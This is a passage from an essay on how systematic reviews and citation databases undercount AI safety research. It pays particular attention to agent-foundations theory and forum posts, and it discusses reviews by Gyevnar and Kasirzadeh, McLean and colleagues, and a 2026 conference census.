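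The most detailed recent figures concern Semantic Scholar. Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, collected papers directly from conference websites. They then asked Semantic Scholar for every paper from four conferences, year by year, and compared the lists:

| Conference | Years | Papers missing | Records that didn't belong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI | 2010–2025 | 6,715 | 7,861 |
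| NeurIPS | 2000–2024 | 2,105 | 2,622 |
| ICLR | 2013–2025 | 6,343 | 6,677 |
| ICML | 2013–2025 | 5,890 | 2,662 |

The records that didn't belong included workshop papers, entries for whole volumes, and duplicates where Semantic Scholar had mismatched a preprint and its published version. Many of the missing papers from 2024 and 2025 were too recent for Semantic Scholar to have processed.

Semantic Scholar probably has most of the 21,000 papers that Ratul and colleagues counted as missing, but a reviewer who filters by conference name can miss many of them. The team searched by conference and year, so a paper filed under arXiv could count as missing. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched ICLR submissions by title instead, and found 96 to 99 per cent of those from 2017 to 2020, with lower rates afterwards. Most of the unmatched submissions were recent papers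 that ICLR had rejected and that had never been on arXiv.

Filtering by publication type is risky for a similar reason. According to *Analysis of the Publication and Document Types in OpenAlex, Web of Science* (2024), Web of Science has no separate publication type for conference proceedings and files them as books, book series or journals.

Searching arXiv directly helps, but it leaves gaps. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that roughly 80 per cent of the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers from 2022 to 2024 in Semantic Scholar have an arXiv identifier, so an arXiv search would miss about a fifth of them. None of these studies measured AI safety separately, and the rate for alignment theory could be quite different.

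### An early count of AI safety research

A database can also influence which topics a reviewer searches for. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications from 1985 to 2019 using Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar. They found that Web of Science had relatively little on such a new field. Google Scholar had a great deal, including important preprints, but the quality varied and the results were hard to explore. Scopus seemed a good compromise between volume and quality and allowed flexible searches.

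They therefore adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90 per cent of a sample of results was relevant. Then they ran the same queries in all three databases. Some of the queries were:

| Topic | Query, simplified |
| --- | --- |
| General | "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", with "artificial" and "ethics" |
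| Interruptibility and corrigibility | either word, with "AI" and "risk" |
| Reward hacking | "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming", with "AI" |

Corrigibility is, roughly, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The other queries covered AI ethics, AI policy, explainability, interpretability, fairness, privacy, safe exploration and distributional shift (a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on).

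Juric and colleagues ran no query for decision theory, logical uncertainty, embedded agency, instrumental convergence or mesa-optimization. In mesa-optimization, a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The researchers knew of this work, since they call the mesa-optimizer an important concept for long-term research and cite MIRI's agent-foundations agenda. They say they covered as many subfields as they could and left improvements for later. They also gave up on searching for verifiability because they couldn't find a query that returned relevant enough results.

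Most of the queries searched every field of a record, so a paper on decision theory could turn up if its record contained "AI safety". It would then count towards the general topic, and readers couldn't tell how much decision theory the results included.

The 90 per cent figure measures precision (the share of results that are relevant), not recall (the share of relevant works that the search finds). Narrowing a query often improves precision but lowers recall. For instance, requiring the word "ethics" probably removed many irrelevant papers about other kinds of alignment, but it would also remove a mathematical paper on value alignment that never used the word.

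Adjusting the queries in Scopus made this worse for theory. A phrase that researchers use mainly on forums returns few results in Scopus, so the reviewer sees no reason to keep it in the query.

The results look very different from the alignment research described in the previous section. The journals with the most articles on technical AI safety were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200). Fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms were among the most common techniques. One likely reason is that the interpretability query required only "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability", and many applied machine-learning papers match that query.

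Juric and colleagues acknowledge that much interesting research never reaches peer-reviewed outlets and is available only as preprints, or in blogs and their comments. They think this makes ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. They suggest that low counts for interruptibility and reward hacking could partly reflect decisions not to publish, and mention that MIRI was keeping most of its work private for security reasons. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether few people study a topic, its researchers write on forums, or they keep their results to themselves.

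### Following citations from paper to paper

In snowballing, reviewers find papers by following citations, so they don't depend on guessing the right search terms. They check the works that a paper cites (backward snowballing) or later works that cite the paper (forward snowballing).

Snowballing, or following citations from known papers, can add many papers to a review. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Their database search returned 1,235 papers, of which they selected 41. Snowballing from nine seed papers added 807 to screen, and following the references of the 41 selected papers added 1,070 more. By their figures, 82 of the 123 papers that passed screening came from snowballing, twice as many as from the databases. They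 then dropped 11 of the 123 for low quality.

Reviewers may still exclude a work after finding it. Lee and colleagues excluded grey literature, although they accepted regulatory documents and credible industry publications. If a reference had led them to a forum post, they would probably have discarded the post during screening.

A newcomer to AI safety used forward snowballing on a larger scale to build a database of papers written since 2020. He asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for as many AI safety papers as it could find and added existing lists, which gave him about 350 seed papers. Then he collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as AI safety, read and summarised them, and tagged them by topic and method. The database now has close to 4,000 papers.

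Its creator warns that blog posts and other work without an arXiv version are underrepresented, and that the choice of seed papers biases the collection. The threshold of three citations can also exclude theory papers that are on arXiv. For example, a preprint on embedded agency that cites two seed papers and ten forum posts about AI safety would be left out, because only the two seed papers count. Lowering the threshold to one would include it, but would also bring in many papers that mention AI safety only in passing.

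Reviews can also miss new preprints. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected papers through citations and subject listings in indexes, and acknowledges that both may miss a preprint nobody has cited yet. Forward snowballing can find such a preprint through its own references, but only once a database has processed them, and indexes are slow to process recent preprints.

### A forum post that the search never reaches

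Snowballing can miss an influential forum post. In an invented example, a reviewer starts from paper S, and the literature also includes papers A, B and D and forum posts F, G and H. Post F introduces a useful definition and has 5,000 readers.

| Link | In the database? |
| --- | --- |
| Paper A cites paper S | Yes |
| Paper B cites paper S | Yes |
| Paper A cites paper D | Yes |
| Paper B cites post F | No, because F has no record |
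| Post F links to paper S | No, because the database doesn't process F |
| Posts G and H link to post F | No, for the same reason |

Forward snowballing from S finds A and B, and backward snowballing from A then finds D. Another round finds nothing new, so the search ends with four papers. B cites post F, and F links to S, but the database records neither connection. More readers or more posts linking to F wouldn't help, because the database doesn't record those either.

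Real databases lose B's reference in much the same way. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that the database extracts a paper's references, tries to match each one to a work it already has, and drops references to works it doesn't have.

A reviewer who opened paper B and read its reference list would see post F. This makes backward snowballing by hand more useful for finding informal sources than software that relies on a database. But if paper B had used the definition without citing the post, or if only other forum posts had discussed it, the reviewer would have to search the forum itself to find it.

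### Why missing records lower citation counts

The missing link from F to S also lowers the citation count of paper S, which is in the database. Three documents in the example cite S, but the database counts only two.

A citation adds to the count only if the database has the citing document, extracts its references, and matches the right one to the cited work. If $N$ documents cite a work, $a$ is the share of them that the database has, and $m$ is the share of their references to the work that it extracts and matches, the recorded count is:

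$$C = N \times a \times m$$

Several things can lower $m$. OpenAlex notes that many Crossref records include no references, and that it matches references without a DOI less reliably. DOIs are sparse in the data that *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) took from general machine-learning conferences. A reference count can also mislead. SUB Göttingen's *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?* describes an article with a reference count of 18 for which the database has no references.

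*Citing Less Critically* (2026) gives a rough idea of scale. It matched 86.7 per cent of 132,913 citations in arXiv papers to records in Dimensions, another citation database, and removed the rest, nearly 18,000. Some of those may have been to blog posts and reports, and others to ordinary papers with garbled references.

Suppose 60 documents, 40 of them forum posts, cite a theory paper, and 30 papers cite an experimental study. With $m$ at 0.867, the theory paper has about 17 recorded citations and the experimental study has 26. A reviewer who requires at least 20 recorded citations would keep the study and exclude the theory paper, although twice as many documents cite the theory paper. A forum post isn't equivalent to a paper, and some reviewers would defend that ranking. But they should choose it deliberately, and a reviewer who sees only the recorded counts can't tell that there was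 a choice.

A database can also split a theory paper's citations between two versions. If it lists *Logical Induction* and its conference version separately, both could fall below a citation threshold that their combined total would pass.

Adjusting for field and age doesn't fully solve this. OpenAlex divides a work's citations over about four years by the average for works of the same year, type and subfield. This is fairer to recent papers, but the count still omits citations from forum posts. And if OpenAlex classifies a decision theory paper under artificial intelligence, it compares that paper with a much larger and more active literature.

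Automated tools can repeat the error when they assess a whole review. *PARIS* (2026) describes software that carries out literature reviews and scores the quality of the collected papers, partly by how they cite one another. One component looks up references only by DOI, so papers that exist only on arXiv contribute none. If the share of papers with reference data, $c$, is below 40 per cent, the specification multiplies the citation part of the score by $c/0.40$. This part is therefore halved when only 20 per cent of the papers have data. The developers recommend reporting it as missing instead, with the range of possible overall scores.

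*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), a study of papers submitted to ICLR, leaves unavailable citation counts blank and records a zero only if the data support one. It also uses a single dated version of OpenAlex, so another team can check the numbers. Reviewers of AI safety literature could do both with fairly little effort. But a paper with five recorded citations and fifty unrecorded ones from forum posts would still have a count of five, with nothing to mark it as incomplete.

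Undercounting citations does the most harm when reviewers use the counts to choose their seed papers. If a reviewer starts from influential papers, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did, and measures influence by citations, theory papers whose readers mostly write on forums are less likely to be chosen. The papers they cite, and the papers that cite them, then become harder to find too.

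## What two peer-review-only reviews found and missed

Two systematic reviews show how much a conclusion about AI risk research can depend on what the reviewers include. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) kept 383 papers on AI safety and concluded that the field is much broader than its association with existential risk suggests. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, kept 16 articles and concluded that peer-reviewed research on these risks is scarce. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a non-human agent at least as intelligent as a human.

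Both teams relied mainly on peer-reviewed work. They also chose search words and screening criteria, which can exclude even peer-reviewed papers. To judge how a peer-review-only rule affected either review, a reader has to separate its effect from the effects of the search words and screening criteria.

### What the larger review found

The part of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query about the stages of an AI system's life excludes very little, because any paper containing "model", "system", "data" or "design" satisfies it. Among papers on AI, selection therefore depended mostly on whether a paper contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align".

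Those words have other meanings in machine learning. A robust statistical method still works when some of the data are wrong or extreme. In semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, a "safe" method does no worse with the unlabelled examples than without them. The review cites at least three papers on safe learning in this sense. The problem is real, but few people would associate it with the phrase "AI safety".

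The reviewers sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk, starting from a scheme by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory:

| Risk type, largest group first | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that fail on wrong labels or corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody understands; privacy violations |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements; poor modelling choices |
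| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals conflict with human preferences; mesa-optimization |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a model; poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| Undesirable behavior | Agents that modify themselves or resist correction |

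Noise and outliers probably came first partly because the query included "robust", a word that researchers on that problem use often. A query with "corrigibility" and "superintelligence" instead could have produced a different order from the same databases under the same peer-review rule. The screeners' judgement also affected the order, since they rejected about six of every seven records.

The smallest group, undesirable behavior, includes the theory of corrigibility and self-modification, as well as the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, such as Roman Yampolskiy's work on confining a superintelligent AI. But the group's size is a poor measure of how much of the sample bears on existential risk. Mesa-optimization is in another group, although researchers who worry about losing control of AI consider it a central problem. Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own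 reward signal, appears in both groups.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for policy readers, Kasirzadeh (2025) writes that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk. She gives no number. A paper on why agents might resist being switched off can be highly relevant to extinction risk without mentioning it, and that fraction would not include such a paper.

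The most common method was developing and testing algorithms, for example for classifying noisy data. Simulations of learning agents came next, followed by frameworks for analysis, such as benchmarks and verification procedures. About 10 per cent of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. Kasirzadeh says roughly two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk.

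It's hard to tell from these categories how much agent foundations research the sample contains. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count a work as theoretical if its main conclusions come from proofs, philosophical arguments, literature reviews or untested conceptual frameworks. A proof about self-modifying agents and a survey of machine-learning methods would therefore both count as theoretical.

Their map of the vocabulary has a similar problem. They linked terms that appeared in the same title or abstract and got four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. The map includes only terms that occurred at least ten times, so it would leave out "corrigibility" if only five papers used the word.

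### Preprints in the sample

The review is less strict than the phrase "peer-reviewed" suggests. The reviewers started snowballing from 11 seed papers and cite four of them as arXiv papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI safety via debate*, two of the best-known papers in the field.

The sample also includes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimization. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, released it in 2019 on arXiv and as a sequence on the Alignment Forum. The reviewers also cite two works that are effectively technical reports, an unpublished OpenAI paper on safe exploration and an article from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's researchers publish their work on the inner workings of language models.

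Agent foundations isn't completely absent either. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh picked representative works by citation count, and one of their two for undesirable behavior is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and three colleagues. They also cite a research agenda from MIRI.

In practice, the rule was closer to "peer-reviewed work, plus influential exceptions". The paper says "primarily peer-reviewed", but Kasirzadeh later called all 383 papers peer-reviewed. The exceptions improve the review, but they favour informal work that is already famous or closely connected by citations to famous work. A good but obscure preprint had little chance of getting in, while an equally obscure journal article only had to match the query and pass screening.

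The reviewers don't report how many of the 117 records from snowballing passed screening, so readers can't work out how much of the final sample depended on the exceptions.

### Testing the query on theory papers

The query searched only titles, abstracts and author keywords, so anyone can check by hand whether a given paper would match. The table below shows the results for nine texts, all public before the cut-off date of 1 November 2023. (The first post on natural latents is left out because it appeared in late December 2023.) Most of the nine are the agent-foundations works discussed earlier. The others, included for comparison, are Turner's power-seeking paper, the paper on mesa-optimization, and two papers about switching an AI system off.

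| Text | In Web of Science or Scopus? | AI term? | "Safe", "robust" or "align" word? | Found by the database search? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Functional Decision Theory*, preprint | No | No | No | No |
| *Embedded Agency*, arXiv version | No | No | No | No |
| *Logical Induction*, preprint | No | No | No | No |
| Condensed version of *Logical Induction*, TARK | Probably | No | No | No |
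| *Cheating Death in Damascus*, journal article | Very probably | No | No | No |
| *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, NeurIPS | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization*, preprint | No | Yes | Yes, "safety" | No |
| *The Off-Switch Game*, conference paper | Probably | Yes | Yes, "safer" | Probably |
| *Corrigibility*, workshop paper | Possibly | Yes | Yes, "safely" | If indexed |

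The answers about search words assume that the database records added no helpful keywords. "No" in the column on databases means the main collections don't cover preprints. Searching Web of Science's preprint index too wouldn't have found the first three texts, because their abstracts lack the search words.

The abstracts show why. The abstract of *Functional Decision Theory* compares the theory with its rivals on Newcomb's problem and two other standard puzzles, and doesn't mention AI. The abstract of *Embedded Agency* discusses agents that are part of their environment, without describing them as artificial. The abstract of *Logical Induction* is about mathematical statements and uses the digits of π as an example. A human reader who knew the field would recognise all three as alignment theory, mainly from knowing who wrote them and why.

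The search misses seven of the nine texts. Six have no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The seventh, the mesa-optimization paper, is missed only because the databases don't cover it, but it got into the review anyway, presumably through snowballing.

If the reviewers had kept their search terms but included preprints, they would have gained only the mesa-optimization paper from these texts. If they had kept the peer-review rule but added phrases such as "decision theory", "logical induction" and "seek power", they could have found *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the condensed version of *Logical Induction* and the power-seeking paper, all of which were refereed. They would have had to make both changes to find the three remaining preprints.

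These are well-known texts that illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportions say nothing about alignment theory as a whole.

 

The examples do show that a theory paper's absence from a review isn't, by itself, evidence against the peer-review rule.

Whether a paper matches the query can depend on one word. The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* matches only because its last sentence says that uncertainty about objectives leads to "safer designs". If the sentence had said "better designs", the query would have missed one of the most cited papers on controlling AI.

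Adding "decision theory" to the query would bring in a great many irrelevant records, because the phrase is common in medicine and economics. A reviewer also has to know of a subfield before searching for its vocabulary. Even if the search finds a paper, screeners may exclude it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* is a philosophy article about rational choice, and a careful screener would probably have rejected it under the criteria on focus and motivation.

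### From the sample to the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the breadth of the research they found challenges the narrative that links AI safety primarily with existential risk. They think this narrative could put off researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance among people who doubt predictions of existential risk. They would prefer to treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering behind aircraft and medicines.

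The two reviews left out the forums where AI safety is most strongly linked with existential risk. Many writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum took up AI safety because of that risk. Excluding these forums removes a larger share of the work on existential risk than of the work on other subjects, so we can't tell from the remaining papers how common the subject is in the field as a whole.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $n_1$ be the number of works in a review and $p_1$ the share of them about existential risk, with $n_2$ and $p_2$ the same figures for the works left out. The share in the whole literature is:

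$$p=\frac{n_1p_1+n_2p_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

Suppose that 3 per cent of the included works are about existential risk, and that the review left out an equal number of works. (Both figures are invented.) The overall share would be 1.5 per cent if none of the omitted works were about existential risk, and 51.5 per cent if all of them were. Screening more papers from the same databases would give a better estimate of $p_1$ but not of $p_2$.

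The reviewers acknowledge the omission. They ask readers to interpret the findings "with caution" and describe them as a valuable but not exhaustive overview. But the omissions are probably related to the question being studied, which would make the sample biased as well as incomplete. Kasirzadeh doesn't mention the forums in her article, although she usually specifies "published" research. She answers two other objections: that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system, and that talk of extinction usefully attracts attention and money.

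The search words also weaken the comparison with engineering. Safety engineers themselves use the words "safe" and "robust", so a search for them will tend to find papers that resemble safety engineering.

However, the query also excluded many papers on algorithmic bias, privacy or misinformation because they contain no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". These papers have little to do with extinction, so if they count as AI safety, including them would support the review's conclusion. Whether the sample understates or overstates the share of existential-risk research therefore depends on how one defines AI safety.

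Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) address that question in *What Is AI Safety?*. They weren't replying to the review, but their argument helps show what a count of papers can establish. They distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word. Many AI safety researchers would agree that their field covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. But according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in practice these researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal and describe the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems.

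If that is right, the narrative that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh oppose is partly about how people use the term "AI safety". A better test of the narrative would be to look at who uses the term and what they apply it to. Papers about noisy labels can't settle whether the narrative is true, because someone with the narrower concept of AI safety will deny that they are AI safety papers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a broad definition, but they argue for it without counting anything. They think defining the field by harm would be most useful, because researchers would judge each project on its merits, and those studying social and catastrophic harms would join the same discussions. They reject the engineering framing as another unfortunate trend. Their argument would be just as good if 90 per cent of existing research were about extinction. This seems a stronger basis for a broad definition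 than the review's counts, since what a field has studied doesn't determine what it ought to study.

The review does support the narrower claim that, by November 2023, the indexed and mostly refereed literature included several hundred papers that the reviewers judged relevant to safe AI, most of them about practical problems in existing kinds of system. That is enough to refute the claim that all work on making AI safe must involve existential risk. It is also useful to a regulator looking for methods to test a product. It doesn't show that existential risk is a minor concern among AI safety researchers.

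### A wider sample in 2026

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later enlarged the sample to compare AI safety with AI ethics. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two refereed conferences. They knew of no refereed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they started from their earlier 383 papers and added 1,397 from individual researchers and from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, including MIRI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. The added papers, which didn't need to have passed peer review, make up almost four fifths of the safety sample.

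System misspecification, which includes problems such as overfitting and unreliable benchmarks, had replaced noise and outliers as the most common type of risk. The word "catastrophic" appeared almost exclusively in the safety papers when they were compared with ethics papers, but this doesn't mean that most safety papers are about catastrophes.

It is unclear how much of the change came from the looser rule on peer review, because several other things changed as well. The new search ran to July 2025, adding almost two years of research on language models. The reviewers also revised their categories. They dropped undesirable behavior as a risk type and made corrigibility and decision theory examples of "theoretical foundations", one of eight groups of methods for reducing risk. One reviewer labelled the papers from titles and abstracts alone, giving each up to three labels. Because the labelled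 data are public, another researcher could compare the original 383 papers with the new ones from the same years under the same categories, which would come much closer to isolating the effect of the rule.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still left out blog posts, saying that they usually lack useful metadata. Their analysis relied on abstracts, which many posts don't have. They acknowledge that they may have missed changes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Agent foundations is easier to see in this study, which names it and describes it as the formal study of agents' mathematical properties, but a theorist who writes only forum posts would still be missing.

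### Sixteen articles on AGI

McLean and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They accepted only articles in peer-reviewed journals and excluded conference papers, arXiv papers, books, reviews, editorials and grey literature. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and the database of the ACM, a society for computing researchers, on 26 August 2020. An article had to contain a phrase such as "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence" or "strong AI", and a word such as "risk", "safety" or "threat".

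| Step | Articles |
| --- | --- |
| Records from the three databases | 136 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 97 |
| Left after screening titles and abstracts | 17 |
| Left after reading the full texts | 11 |
| Added from the bibliographies of eligible articles | 5 |
| Final sample | 16 |

The five additions bring the number of eligible articles to at least 16. The databases supplied 11 of these, so the search found at most 69 per cent. The choice of search phrases may be one reason it missed the others. The query included "technological explosion" rather than the usual term, "intelligence explosion", which the reviewers use in their introduction. It also didn't include "superintelligence" on its own.

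Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, two assessed existing legal or risk-management standards, and one was a survey. The risks they described included an AGI escaping its owners' control, acquiring unsafe goals, or having poor values. Other articles covered a race to build AGI and institutions unprepared to manage it. Only three articles described what the AGI would do.

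McLean and colleagues concluded from this that there was too little peer-reviewed research on AGI risk, too little modelling, and too little detail about the systems and the settings in which people might use them. They also found that researchers used inconsistent terms. They called for more peer-reviewed work, partly because governments and international bodies rely on it and might otherwise not take the risks seriously.

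Sixteen articles are enough to show that authors use different names for similar things, so the review's complaint about terms is well supported. Its complaint about a shortage of models is much less well supported, because the journal-only rule excluded *The Off-Switch Game*, a conference paper that mathematically models exactly the kind of control problem the review covers. The review counted a game-theoretic model of a race to build AGI as modelling, so it would presumably have counted this one too. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences, but still list the shortage of models among their main findings.

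Their rule suits one of their aims better than the other. They wanted to know how far the large informal literature on AGI had led to formal scientific studies. Counting refereed work is a reasonable way to measure that, though leaving out conferences makes the count too low. But their stated research question was what the risks of AGI are. Books and preprints can also describe real risks, so a list drawn from 16 journal articles could easily be missing important ones.

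They do at least give some idea of what they left out by citing a survey of catastrophic AGI risk by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, which lists 314 sources, fewer than a third of them peer-reviewed journal articles. They infer that books and commentaries dominate the literature, and say that much of this work has shaped their own thinking. The small sample therefore reflects where people publish as well as how much they write.

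Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey appeared in a refereed journal, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it among the literature reviews in their sample. McLean and colleagues excluded reviews, so they couldn't count it. Yampolskiy's 2012 article on confining a superintelligent AI met both teams' criteria. It makes up about 6 per cent of the evidence in McLean and colleagues' review of AGI risk and about 0.25 per cent in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of AI safety.

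## How counts and trends change when forum posts are included

If a review misses a larger share of the works in one subfield than in others, that subfield looks smaller in the review than it is, and a short formula shows by how much.

### The share a review observes

Let $s$ be a subfield's true share of the literature, $a$ the chance that a work from that subfield gets into the review, and $b$ the chance that any other work does. The share that readers of the review see is then roughly:

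$$s_{\text{obs}}=\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

Suppose a literature has 1,000 works, 100 of them on agent foundations, so that $s$ is 10 per cent. If a review includes 20 per cent of those and 60 per cent of everything else, it has 20 works on agent foundations and 540 on other subjects. Agent foundations then makes up about 3.6 per cent of the review.

The formula is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{s_{\text{obs}}}{1-s_{\text{obs}}}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

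In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9. A work on agent foundations is a third as likely to be included as any other work, so the observed odds are 1 to 27. The size of this distortion depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. A review that includes 5 per cent of every subfield gets the shares about right, while a much larger review can get them badly wrong if it includes some subfields at higher rates than others.

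Each of the two chances combines several steps, including refereeing, indexing and the search query. Suppose referees have accepted 40 per cent of the works on agent foundations and the search finds half of those, which gives the 20 per cent. For other works, suppose the figures are 75 and 80 per cent, which gives the 60. The reviewer could then change the rule, the search or both:

| Change to the review | Agent-foundations works | Other works | Agent foundations' share |
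| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
| Accept unrefereed works | 50 | 720 | 6.5% |
| Find every refereed work | 40 | 675 | 5.6% |
| Both | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The second row is generous, since it assumes that the search finds unrefereed works as easily as refereed ones.

Trends can be misleading in the same way. If theorists begin to submit more of their work to journals, and $a$ rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the observed share rises from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent. The subfield would appear to have nearly doubled its share, even though the amount of theory work had not increased.

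Including everything can also distort the shares, because the formula counts each document as one work. Suppose 10 of 100 research projects are in theory, and each theory project produces six forum posts while each of the others produces one paper. Theory then accounts for 60 of 150 documents, or 40 per cent, which is four times its share of projects. A peer-review-only rule would probably understate theory's share.

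### Agent foundations at three conferences

A census published in 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives real numbers for refereed papers. The team collected all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety, and gave each of them one of 17 subdomains. Some of the subdomains were:

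| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

So agent foundations accounts for about one safety paper in 86, and about one in 2,000 of all the papers these conferences accepted.

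The census covers much less than a peer-review-only rule would allow. It leaves out at least three of the peer-reviewed works discussed earlier because they appeared in philosophy journals or at other conferences.

The conferences mostly lack control research as well as theory. Control research looks for ways to use an AI model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and much of it is experimental. The census includes 9 control papers from eight years, while Arb Research's page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists 22 works on control from about one year. Part of the gap may come from labelling, since a language model that has to choose one subdomain could file a control paper under monitoring or safeguards. But control research began largely outside universities, and the people who do it have less need of conference papers. Whether research appears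 at conferences seems to depend on where researchers work as well as what they study.

The census also shows rapid growth:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
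| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team describes this as a 25-fold increase in share, measured from 2019, when there were nine papers. The increase from 2020 is about 12-fold. Both are large, but it's less clear how much of the growth is new research. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can't easily distinguish researchers who have taken up safety from those who have started describing the same work in safety terms.

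In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could get had such a link. The team concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. That is probably true of conference papers, but organisations also publish in other ways. OpenAI, for example, releases a report called a system card with its models, and Arb Research notes that these 60-page documents now contain much of the company's public safety work. An organisation that moved from conference papers to reports like these would appear in the census to be doing less safety research.

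The team acknowledges most of this. They write that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts are a large part of safety work, and that readers should take the census as a picture of how safety fits into machine-learning research, not as a study of the whole field. They also call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes fuzzy, and they didn't score papers for relevance to existential risk because language models judged it poorly. They publish the model's reasoning for every safety paper but report no error rate for its labels. The agent foundations category has only 27 papers, so ten labelling mistakes in either direction would move its share to about 0.7 or 1.6 per cent, which is still small.

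### What 27 papers imply about the whole field

Running the formula backwards gives the true share of agent foundations for any assumed ratio of $b$ to $a$. Here $b/a$ is how many times likelier other safety research is to reach one of the three conferences:

| Assumed ratio $b/a$ | True share of agent foundations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 30 | 26.0% |

All four ratios are guesses, and the census can't rule any of them out because it has no data on work that researchers never submitted.

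The 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues gives a rough idea of how high the ratio might go. Alignment foundations was the largest of their five clusters, so it must have contained more than a fifth of the items. For a true share of 20 per cent to shrink to 1.2 per cent, other safety research would have to be about 21 times as likely to reach the conferences. That ratio is probably too high for today, because Kirchner and colleagues counted every post as one item, their cluster was broader than agent foundations, and experimental work on language models has grown greatly since 2022. A ratio of 1 seems just as implausible, because many of the best-known works in the subfield never appeared in a refereed venue.

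### How Arb Research compiled its list

The annual map by Arb Research, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has no peer-review requirement, so it offers a view from the other side. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers the year to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team gathered links from:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
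- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under the "AI" tag
- four other people's collections of links
- a year of Twitter, and the pages of several conferences and workshops

The second source matters a great deal for theory. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Researchers often assert that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent because it is outside its environment. The abstract contains none of the three search phrases. It also has no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query would have missed the paper too.

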